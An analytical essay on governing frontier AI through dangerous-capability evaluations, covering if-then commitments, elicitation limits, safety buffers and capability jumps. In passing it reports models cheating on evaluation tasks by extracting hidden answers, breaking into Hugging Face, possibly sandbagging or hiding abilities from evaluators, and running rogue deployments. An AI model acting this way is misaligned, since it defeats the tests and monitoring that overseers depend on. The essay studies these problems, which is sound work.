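# What critics and defenders of evaluation-centered AI governance disagree about, and what evidence would settle it

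## How governance by testing works, and who disputes it

Evaluation-centered AI governance is any arrangement, voluntary or legal, in which test results determine what an AI developer must or may do next. The tests, called dangerous capability evaluations or "evals", check whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. A worrying result should lead the developer to add safeguards, tighten security, delay release, or halt training.

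The approach exists because developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Waiting for a dangerous ability to appear before making rules would be too late, but requiring expensive safeguards now may guard against a danger that never comes. Tying safeguards to test results means rule-makers don't have to predict which abilities will appear. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that builds such tests, worked out the first version with outside advisers in early 2023, as its policy director Chris Painter recounted in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025). Companies began publishing policies along these lines later that year.

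### A threshold, a test and a promise

Governance by testing is built on if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model reaches this capability, we will have these safeguards in place or stop". Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea and has since joined the AI developer Anthropic, gave a detailed example in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Few people know how to produce a chemical or biological weapon, and fewer still both know how and want to. In his example, a model that could coach a novice as a human expert would, answering questions and looking at photographs of the work in progress, would make that knowledge available to anyone with an account.

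The developer (or a regulator) starts by writing down a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards or a halt should follow. Karnofsky's threshold is, roughly, that the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, the person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and a substantial chance is, for instance, anything above 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, with Covid-19 and its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths as one point of reference.

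In the ideal test of this threshold, researchers would give people who fit the description basic equipment, textbooks and a search engine, give half of them the model as well, and count how many in each half produced and released a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. Volunteers can attempt the hardest laboratory steps on a harmless stand-in, which is informative but slow and expensive. A human expert can play the part of a future model over Slack, which shows where novices get stuck and produces transcripts that testers can turn into questions for an automated test. The cheapest substitute is a simple test, such as a set of biology or chemistry questions, and most evaluations in 2024 were of roughly this kind.

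A low quiz score is stronger evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous. Answering exam questions is easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work, so a model that scores below a person without AI help is unlikely to be able to give that guidance. Painter calls this an inability argument, meaning that the model is safe because it cannot do the harm. A model with a high score may have memorised similar questions from its training data, or it may know the textbook but be unable to help when a culture dies in the lab. The developer then has to build a harder test or assume that the model can do the harm.

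A low score is only as reliable as the testers' effort to draw out the model's best performance, which the field calls elicitation. This takes skill, time and money, because the same model might do far better with a different prompt, some extra training or access to tools. Even then, the testers may miss something. Karnofsky therefore allows for a safety buffer: the safeguards are required once results suggest that the model is near the threshold, before anyone has shown that it has crossed it.

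If the score falls inside the buffer, the developer may release the model only with safeguards that reliably stop even a determined person from extracting the advice. A "red team" tries to extract it, and the developer accepts the safeguards only if the team fails. The developer may also store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Theft matters even if the public version refuses every dangerous request, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

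OpenAI went through a version of these steps in 2026, for hacking rather than weapons. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that, after an earlier warning and a further round of evaluations, the company believed its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In the company's account, a suitably equipped Astra could discover previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on a wide range of hardened systems without a human directing each step. The designation required stronger safeguards, which use substantial resources. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. She also reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains the threshold. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran evaluations against it, judged the outcome and could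 change the text, and much of the criticism of governance by testing starts from that fact.

### Where the procedure lives today

Governance by testing works mostly through company documents called frontier safety policies, in which each developer publishes its thresholds, its tests and its promised responses. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve of them, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, xAI and Anthropic, which calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy. The policies have never been uniform. When Karnofsky compared the three most detailed in 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had tied particular safeguards to particular capability levels, while Google DeepMind chose its safeguards case by case. Developers also do much of the testing themselves, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen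 internal safety evaluations* noted in November 2026.

Third-party evaluators are organisations other than the developer that test its models or review its risk claims. Governments run a few of them. One is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has tested pre-release snapshots of Anthropic's models for a tendency to sabotage safety research. METR, a private evaluator, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. One of its staff also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

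Until recently, outsiders often saw only a finished model, shortly before its release. That has begun to change as embedded evaluators work inside developers with nearly the access of an employee. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire "deep access" to its internal models and systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) puts its own share at six people for four months.

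Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and elsewhere have started to write parts of the procedure into law. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in autumn 2026 that no law yet required developers to submit to an outside evaluation.

### What the parties want

People who defend governance by testing argue that costly action needs a trigger and that a test result is the best one available, though they seldom claim that the tests are good. Karnofsky presents the if-then commitment as a compromise between people who expect dangerous models soon and people who expect them late or never. Safeguards arrive in time if the first group is right, and companies spend little beyond the tests if the second group is. Painter, who has advised companies, adds that once the next model depends on having good security, executives stop treating the security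 team as a nicety and hire for it. He helped design these policies and offers no figures, so his account should be discounted somewhat. Still, this benefit would remain even if the tests turned out to be inaccurate.

Other defenders attach conditions to their support. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, writes in *When can we trust model evaluations?* that behavioural tests are probably enough to measure a model's capabilities, but he doubts that they can establish alignment, meaning whether the model's aims match those its developers intended. Apollo Research, whose work is testing models, wants testing to start much earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concedes that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because the problem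 arose long before the model was finished. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published a day later, warned that even embedded evaluations may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight.

One group of critics wants development to stop unless somebody shows that it is safe. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI argues that because leading experts have warned of human extinction but disagree wildly about its probability, its timing and how to prevent it, developers should have to prove that a research programme will not kill everyone before they pursue it. Evaluators reverse this burden of proof by letting development proceed until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. The pause movement also demands a halt. Holly Elmore, one of its organisers, no longer hopes that a frightening test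 result will shock lawmakers into acting. In an exchange reproduced in *I do admit, it’s not obvious developing this is helping?*, she wrote that no scientific result "will do the advocacy work for us". Jim Babcock replied that evals are also for experts, who need to know the current situation.

Part of this demand has since come, unexpectedly, from OpenAI. On 30 November 2026, it proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported. To determine when a system has become more powerful, OpenAI suggested measuring perplexity (how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text), alongside other evaluations. Short of an outright ban, then, shifting the burden of proof changes who loses when test results are inconclusive, but it still requires tests.

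That is a problem if the measurements are as weak as another group of critics believes. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do or reliably forecast what later models will do, and so should not be the main way of ensuring safety. Anka Reuel told NPR that evaluating systems of several interacting agents is "a mess." In *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues worry more about how people interpret the scores. They say policymakers already make high-stakes decisions based on questionable interpretations of benchmark results, and should ask what exactly someone is claiming, what the test covered, and whether the two match.

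Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research sees the same weakness but is less pessimistic. He told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much about a model outside the specific settings of a test. He also thinks testing has produced fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to serve some very long-term goal.

Anton Leicht, who writes on the politics of AI, accepts the tests as a cornerstone of safety policy but distrusts the funding and publicity around them. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written around the end of 2024, Leicht pointed out that the same donors often fund both the evaluators and the groups lobbying for more evaluation, which makes them easy for opponents to attack. Alarming results attract attention and make the developer's product look powerful. One camp reads such a result as proof of danger, while the other objects that somebody prompted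 the model to misbehave. The developer then releases the model anyway, and everyone gets a little more used to ignoring alarming results. Leicht wants the people who run the tests to be clearly separate from those who campaign for them, and wants results to end in a plain recommendation, ranging from no release to release without limits.

### Cruxes

A crux is a question on which a different answer would change the policy a person favours. Several of the complaints above are not cruxes, because the defenders already grant them. Karnofsky, for example, writes that it will probably never be possible to fully rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, and that voluntary commitments alone are unlikely to keep the risks low.

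Two officials can agree that a biology quiz cannot show whether a model could coach a novice, yet disagree about what to do. One expects abilities to grow in small steps, so she keeps the quiz, sets a low threshold for alarm and tests often. The other thinks the next model could jump straight past that threshold, so he wants to halt training until someone has a better test. Since they already agree that the quiz is flawed, more proof of that would not change their minds, but evidence about the size of the steps could.

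Karnofsky comes close to stating a crux himself. He wrote in 2024 that if progress led to extremely dangerous capabilities within the next few years, one should not assume that if-then commitments would be developed enough to contain them. Two years later, OpenAI had a model at its Critical level for hacking.

The dispute over testing turns on a fairly small number of questions:

- Which conditions must all hold before a test prevents any harm?
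- How far can a model's abilities jump between one test and the next?
- Does the danger begin at release, or earlier, while the developer is still training the model or using it in-house?
- Can the science of measurement mature before the models outgrow it?
- How far can anyone trust developers to test their own products and report what they find?
- Has a test result ever made a developer act differently from how it would have acted anyway?
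- Does testing prepare the way for stronger rules or displace them, as people have argued since the first scaling policies of 2023?
- Which of the alternatives could a government actually adopt?
- What evidence should change each side's mind, and how much of it is already in?

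## The conditions that must all hold for a test to prevent harm

Suppose a developer trains a model that could coach a novice through making a biological weapon. Six conditions must all hold for a test to prevent an attack, and most disputes about testing concern one or two of them.

| Link | How it breaks | Question in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone foresaw the threat and set a threshold | Nobody thought to test for that ability | Can the science of measurement mature in time? |
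| 2. Testers ran the test before harm was possible | The ability arrived between two tests, or did damage during training | How far do abilities jump? Does the danger begin before release? |
| 3. The test detected the ability | Testers failed to draw it out, or the model hid it | Can the science of measurement mature in time? |
| 4. Whoever ran the test reported the result truthfully | The developer softened or withheld it | How far can anyone trust developers? |
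| 5. Someone was obliged to act on the result | The developer ignored the threshold or rewrote it | Do results ever bind? |
| 6. The action was sufficient | The safeguards failed, or a rival released an equally capable model without them | What could a government adopt? |

Whether testing prepares the way for stronger rules or displaces them is a separate matter, because it concerns what would exist if nobody tested.

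Company policies cover these conditions unevenly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. No company scored above 10% for a process to find kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. Anthropic scored 100% on how often to test, while seven companies scored 10% or less. OpenAI scored 90% for explaining its elicitation methods, while five others scored zero. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The highest score for a commitment to halt development was 50%, and no company scored above 25% for proof that safeguards against misuse would meet their own targets.

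These grades are for documents, and a company may test more or less carefully than its documents promise. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since the grading. Some low scores may reflect how new the field is, but that is a poor excuse for the zeros on promising not to interfere, because such a promise requires no new science.

### What a reassuring result assumes

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines the first three links closely. It begins with the inability argument, that a model is safe if testers cannot get it to do the test tasks.

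For a model that already exists, that reasoning depends on three assumptions: the testers have thought of every way the model could do harm; any model capable of a given harm would also pass the test for it, so failing the test rules that harm out; and the testers have drawn out what the model can really do.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify all three assumptions when the worry is misuse, because testers only have to find what a human attacker would find. Testers can also gain an advantage over attackers by using a version of the model that has no safety training and that they may train further, while the public gets monitored access. When the worry is a model acting on its own, testers have no comparable standard to meet. The model might notice a route to harm that no human considered, take one that does not require the tested skill, or deliberately underperform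 on the test. Barnett and Thiergart consider the first assumption much harder to defend in this case and do not see how anyone could currently defend the other two.

Their follow-up a month later, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, is also more pessimistic about misuse. Testers could outdo attackers in principle, but the paper calls it extremely likely that current tests miss important threats or abilities. If a developer publishes the model's weights or a thief steals them, attackers can do nearly everything the testers could. Outsiders also cannot know how good a hostile state's specialists are, because that information is secret.

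Under safety policies, developers also use tests of current models to decide whether it is safe to train a future one. They look for a precursor, a milder ability that should appear before the dangerous one, as basic programming comes before writing code with a hidden back door. Barnett and Thiergart list seven further assumptions behind this practice.

| Assumption about future models | Can developers justify it, in Barnett and Thiergart's view? |
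|---|---|
| Testers have covered every threat the next models could pose | Perhaps for misuse, though not yet; not for autonomous models |
| The tasks are a good measure of the precursor | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| Testers have drawn out the precursor fully | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| The dangerous ability cannot appear without the precursor | Not rigorously at present |
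| The gap between the two is wide enough for a test to fall inside it | Not robustly, since nobody can predict its size |
| Someone is tracking everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, if developers have to report honestly |
| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | Not yet, and danger may arrive before anyone has a track record |

They would require developers to publish such a list and defend it to outside experts. If the experts find the defence inadequate for a high-risk system, development should stop, even if no test has found anything alarming.

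A regulator applying Barnett and Thiergart's rule strictly might have halted work in 2026 over a model that its reviewer, METR, considered low-risk. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found it inadequate. The argument relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it, citing its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Barnett and Thiergart could fairly answer that the halt need only have lasted until Anthropic submitted the better evidence.

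### Lower and upper bounds

Success on a test gives a firm lower bound on a model's ability, since a model that breaks into a server can do at least that much. Failure is much harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or more attempts. On a hacking test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one common type of memory flaw. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of those flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart use this example to argue that no one can tell when testers have done enough to draw out a model's full ability. The inability argument depends on an upper bound, meaning a limit on what the model can do, and they think tests cannot supply one.

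Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, formally proves a related asymmetry. At a wine tasting, a guest who cannot tell two wines apart will eventually give himself away to a host who can, but a guest who can tell them apart can pretend otherwise without the host knowing. An evaluator can likewise establish the least that a model can distinguish but never the most, because even harder testing will not expose a model that perfectly imitates a weaker one. Mahran concludes that a claim of inability based on behaviour alone must assume that the model is cooperating.

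The proof concerns what a model could conceal if it understood its evaluator well enough, and does not establish whether any existing model does this. It also covers only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for completing a dangerous task. How much the proof should worry a regulator depends on how likely deliberate concealment is.

Outside reviewers raised the same problem with a real safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Google DeepMind had argued that its model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the tests observed behaviour on specific tasks, while the claim was that the model lacked dangerous internal capabilities. It also reports that nothing proved the model had not deliberately underperformed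 (sandbagged). The reviewers could not tell which decisions the safety case was meant to support, which is a weakness in the fifth link.

METR has produced upper bounds anyway, by stating the assumptions they depend on. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes. It then extrapolated the past trend on aggressive assumptions and got 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Most other extrapolations stayed below 20 hours. METR judged even 20 hours too little for a model to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on its own against people trying to shut it down.

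The estimate excluded any breakthrough that would depart from the trend. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI, including that it had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically. METR published a summary of these assurances and said it had not verified them. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR began asking for such assurances with GPT-5. They are close to what Barnett and Thiergart asked for, except that nobody has to stop if one turns out to be weak.

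When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, so it used other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

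METR had more success using broader evidence. In early 2026 it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and how the companies used and monitored them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. The second finding is an upper bound on what the agents could do, and METR says its access let it drop the caveats it had attached to earlier upper bounds. METR was describing its own work to its donors, and it expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. Even so, the result suggests that Barnett and Thiergart are right about the limits of behavioural tests on their own, and that other evidence can sometimes compensate for those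 limits temporarily.

If a score shows only the minimum a model can do, safeguards matched to that score will be too weak. Barnett and Thiergart therefore want thresholds set much lower than they would need to be if tests were reliable. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on AI hacking tools, argues that the developer should publish each result as a lower bound and disclose how it tried to elicit the ability. The paper admits that the same uncertainty is also the best argument for a policy it criticises, restricting who may use the model.

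### Multiplying the links

If all six links must hold, the chance that testing prevents a given harm is the product of six probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier links held. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the following numbers are illustrative.

If each of the six links has a 0.9 chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9⁶, or 0.53. A critic who is moderately doubtful about everything might put each link at 0.7, which gives 0.12. Another critic might put five links at 0.9 but doubt that anyone will be obliged to act and put that link at 0.2, which also gives 0.12.

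Both critics think testing will fail about seven times in eight, but they should favor different remedies. A law that raised the probability for the obligation to act to 0.9 would raise the second critic's estimate that testing prevents harm to 0.53. It would raise the first critic's estimate only from 0.12 to 0.15, because he would still doubt the other five links. He needs improvement in nearly every link, or a different policy. Better tests would barely change the second critic's estimate, which would reach only 0.20 even if the other five links were perfect. Several documented cases of a developer giving up a profitable release because of a test result could change her mind completely, but would barely affect his.

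Multiplying guessed probabilities can also make a forecast too pessimistic. Before the 2016 US primaries, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him an even chance at each, or under 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's explanation that a forecaster judging a later stage has to imagine a world in which all the earlier ones succeeded. A developer that foresaw a threat, tested for it in time, found it and disclosed it is probably more careful than most, and by then the public knows about the danger, so the developer should be more likely than average to act.

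The links may also share a cause of failure, most obviously competitive pressure. A developer afraid of losing its lead has reasons to cut testing short, present results favorably, interpret its promises narrowly and settle for cheap safeguards. A shared cause can make the chain hold more often on average than multiplying the links' probabilities suggests. If a single cause decided all six links together and each held 90% of the time, the whole chain would also hold 90% of the time. But the failures would cluster in the periods of fiercest competition, which may be when the most dangerous models appear. If pressure cut four otherwise independent links from 90% to 60%, the chance of the whole chain holding would fall from 53% to 10%, so a good record from a calmer period is poor evidence of how the chain would perform under intense competition.

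Some policies explicitly allow for this pressure. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies that let the company judge its safeguards against competitors' practices. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that text but still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

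One weak link can also weaken others. Anthropic (2026) attributed that rewrite to a combination of ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and high-level safeguards that no company could easily put in place alone. Because the results were ambiguous, Anthropic had only a weak case for the collective action that the strongest safeguards needed. Clearer tests might therefore have strengthened the last two links as well as the third.

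### Testing compared with the alternative

Testing that averts the harm about one time in eight could still be worth having, or it could be worse than nothing, depending on what would exist without it. Suppose that without testing, a government has a 30% chance of adopting a stricter rule, such as a licence to train large models, and that the rule would avert the harm 80% of the time. The overall chance of averting the harm is then 24%. Adding testing that independently averts the harm 12% of the time raises the overall chance to 33%, provided that testing doesn't change the chance of the stricter rule being adopted.

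Testing could raise the chance of the stricter rule. Barnett and Thiergart themselves note that an alarming result can give governments a shared reference point and build support for restrictions. If the chance rose to 40%, the total would be 0.40. But testing might reassure politicians that somebody is handling the problem. If the chance fell to 10%, the total would be 0.19, which is worse than having no tests. The break-even point in this example is about 17%.

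If the stricter rule had only a 10% chance, testing would do more good than harm even if it eliminated that chance. To show that testing does harm, a critic therefore has to argue that the chain is weak, that something better was achievable, and that testing makes it less likely.

Defenders reply that testing only has to add to other protections, an approach engineers call defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* illustrates it with slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. If the other protections would stop half of all attempts, adding an independent chain that works 12% of the time cuts the share of attempts that succeed from 50% to 44%. That reduction matters when the harm would be catastrophic, provided the tests do not lead people to neglect the other protections.

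Layering protections greatly reduces risk only if the layers fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten protections that each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the chance that all ten fail is still one in ten. One possible shared cause they list is unwillingness to pay the "safety tax", the performance or money that a developer gives up to be safe. Competitive pressure can also make several layers fail together. Dung and Mai left evaluations out of their comparison, but they consider evaluations a promising extra layer because evaluations work so differently from the training methods they studied.

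Multiplying the six links together is the wrong model when a harm can be stopped another way, or when one of the links can fail without consequence. Anthropic could not tell from its tests whether its models had crossed its threshold for biological weapons, but it switched on the stronger safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, so it did not need a conclusive test. Multiplying the links also suits a single irreversible catastrophe better than many smaller harms such as fraud, where catching some cases is useful even if others get through.

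Critics can answer that if-then commitments make the layers depend on each other. If a developer strengthens its safeguards only after an alarming test result, a test that misses a dangerous ability also leaves the safeguards weaker than they should be. Testing adds a layer only when other protections, such as routine monitoring or security against theft, operate whatever the score. Those protections are also imperfect, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that attackers still get past developers' safeguards at a high rate.

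## How fast capabilities jump between one test and the next

Every test result goes out of date as the developer keeps training. A developer might test a model in January, find nothing dangerous, and by April have a better model that nobody has tested. If the improvement is modest, the April model should still be inside the safety buffer at the next test, but if it is large, the model may already be past the danger line.

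Defenders and critics of periodic testing agree that models keep improving and that tests take time. They disagree about how large the biggest jump in capabilities between tests is compared with the buffer, and this comparison is at least partly measurable.

### Buffers in company policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, from September 2023, aimed for a sixfold buffer between the point where a test would raise the alarm and the next capability level. The buffer was measured in "effective compute", meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. A model that just missed the alarm at one test could therefore increase fourfold in effective compute before the next test and still be a factor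 of 1.5 below the next level. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching that level.

Other companies chose different intervals. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning.

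A sixfold increase in effective compute does not mean a sixfold increase in any particular skill, so these buffers protect people only if dangerous skills rise predictably with compute. Sceptics of periodic testing doubt that they do. Even with a buffer, every test so far might be below the alarm threshold while a developer's own staff see a 10% chance that the next fourfold scale-up will produce a model that needs much stronger safeguards. Someone would still have to make the hard decision about whether 10% is low enough to go ahead.

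Anthropic now relies less on fixed steps. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers instead make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. Anthropic also publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models together. Under version 3.0, these came every three to six months, according to the AI blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. For automated research, Anthropic says only that it may be sensible to add a buffer of earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder safeguards.

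### How long a buffer lasts

Suppose a model's ability doubles every *d* months and testers set the alarm a factor of *B* below the danger line. Ability has to grow *B*-fold to get from one to the other, which takes log₂(*B*) doublings. So:

warning time = *d* × log₂(*B*)

If a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled human 40 hours, a fourfold buffer puts the alarm at 10-hour tasks, two doublings earlier. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time for task length at 196 days since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. METR lowered some recent values by up to 20% in March. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AISI and Anthropic were about four months.

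The developer does not learn that a model has crossed the alarm level until the next test, so any delay before that test shortens the warning time.

| Doubling time | A fourfold buffer lasts | Left after a three-month wait for the next test | Left after a sudden threefold step, with no wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 13 months | 10 months | 2.7 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 5 months | 1.7 months |
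| 89 days | 6 months | 3 months | 1.2 months |

Safeguards also take time to build. If building them takes six months and the developer tests every three months, it needs nine months of warning. That requires a buffer of 2.6 at the slowest of these rates, 4.8 at the middle one and 8.4 at the fastest.

The table's last column shows the effect of a sudden jump in ability. If a new training method multiplies ability by *J* almost overnight, it uses up log₂(*J*) doublings and leaves *d* × log₂(*B*/*J*). A threefold jump uses up about four-fifths of a fourfold buffer. A fourfold jump uses up all of it, so a model just short of the alarm on Monday would be at the danger line on Tuesday, however slowly models were improving before. A wider buffer would help, and so would tests during the training run if the ability builds up gradually over the run. Testing finished models every day would not help,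 because there would be no intermediate model to test.

Each extra doubling of *B* brings the alarm forward by one doubling time, and the developer spends that extra time paying for safeguards on models that don't need them yet. This trade-off gets worse as progress speeds up, even without sudden jumps. If the doubling time halves, a developer has to square its buffer to get the same warning, going from 4 to 16, or from 6 to 36.

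### Jumps that come from the scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3's score on simple arithmetic stayed near zero across several model sizes and then rose sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. On one large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gave credit for a near miss.

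Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens (pieces of text), the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent. If only a perfect answer counts, the expected score is *p*¹⁰. That is 0.1% when *p* is 0.5, 3% at 0.7, 35% at 0.9, and 90% at 0.99. A plot of this score therefore looks flat and then leaps, even if *p* improves steadily.

This result supports the defenders of testing, because a tester with a finer metric can sometimes see a leap coming. But the leap can still be dangerous, because many harms happen only if every step succeeds. If an intrusion takes ten steps and the attacker cannot recover from a failed one, improving from 90% to 99% reliability on each step raises the chance of success from about 35% to about 90%. To predict that jump from the finer metric, testers need to know the reliability of each step, how many steps the harm takes, and how often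 a human or a second attempt can repair a failure.

### The record since 2024

Progress looks fairly smooth on the broadest measures. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the institute found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. In September 2026 it put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the index has kept rising at close to the faster rate. This is evidence against the view that abilities arrive in unpredictable jumps, at least for general ability.

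The change in 2024 is more awkward for the defenders. When Epoch AI examined four metrics in April 2026, three showed an acceleration. Two separate lines fitted those three best, one for reasoning models, which produce a chain of intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then rose two to three times as fast. The size of the jump is uncertain, because the fourth metric showed no acceleration and several other curves fitted nearly as well on any single metric. Developers had also made several changes within the same few months, including using more reinforcement learning after the main training and more computing power when the model answers. A test schedule tied only to the size of the main training run would probably have missed much of this improvement, which is the kind of gain Anthropic's three-month rule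 existed to cover.

A smaller step seems to have come in spring 2026. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index, on which its best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview landed about 5.8 points above that trend, equivalent to about five months of progress at the earlier rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was back within about a point of the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cautioned that Mythos was a single data point and that an unusually large, unrepeatable increase in training compute might explain it. Whether the step was a one-off matters a great deal for forecasting, but a developer relying on an eight-month buffer loses five months of it either way.

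METR's task-length trend cannot show whether the growth rate has changed again, because the best models are now near the upper limit of its task suite. After Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, Understanding AI pointed out that an apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

Progress looks less smooth on narrower measures. In May 2026 the UK AISI reported that two models had exceeded its trends for hacking tasks, although the general index was roughly on trend. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best score was 0.5% around the benchmark's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 63% in September on the foundation's standard setup.

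That is about as steep a rise as anyone has recorded, yet someone who tested every new leading model would have seen an intermediate score. Quarterly tests might have been enough. But on the same day in September, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different setup, which used memory-handling features designed by OpenAI. The increase from 63% required no new training, so a test schedule that waits for new models would miss such a gain. An attacker who finds better software for an old model could produce one at any time.

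### Why a smooth average can hide a jump

An index that averages many skills can rise smoothly even when each skill improves suddenly. In a hypothetical index of fifty skills, each scored from 0 to 100, every skill might jump from 0 to 100 in a single day. If those days were spread evenly over five years, the index would rise by a steady 20 points a year, and a statistician who saw only the index would report smooth progress. If just one skill went from 10 to 90 between two tests, the index would gain 1.6 points, which would be easy to overlook.

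Models' skills are very uneven. A survey of recent experiments, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), found that agents stayed coherent through long coding projects but struggled to operate software by looking at the screen. The tasks they could manage in this kind of visual work were ten to a hundred times shorter than in text. When a harmful project needs both skills, years of progress in the stronger one make no visible difference until the weaker one catches up and the project becomes possible. An ordinary improvement in the weaker skill can therefore look like a sudden jump in the ability to carry out the project.

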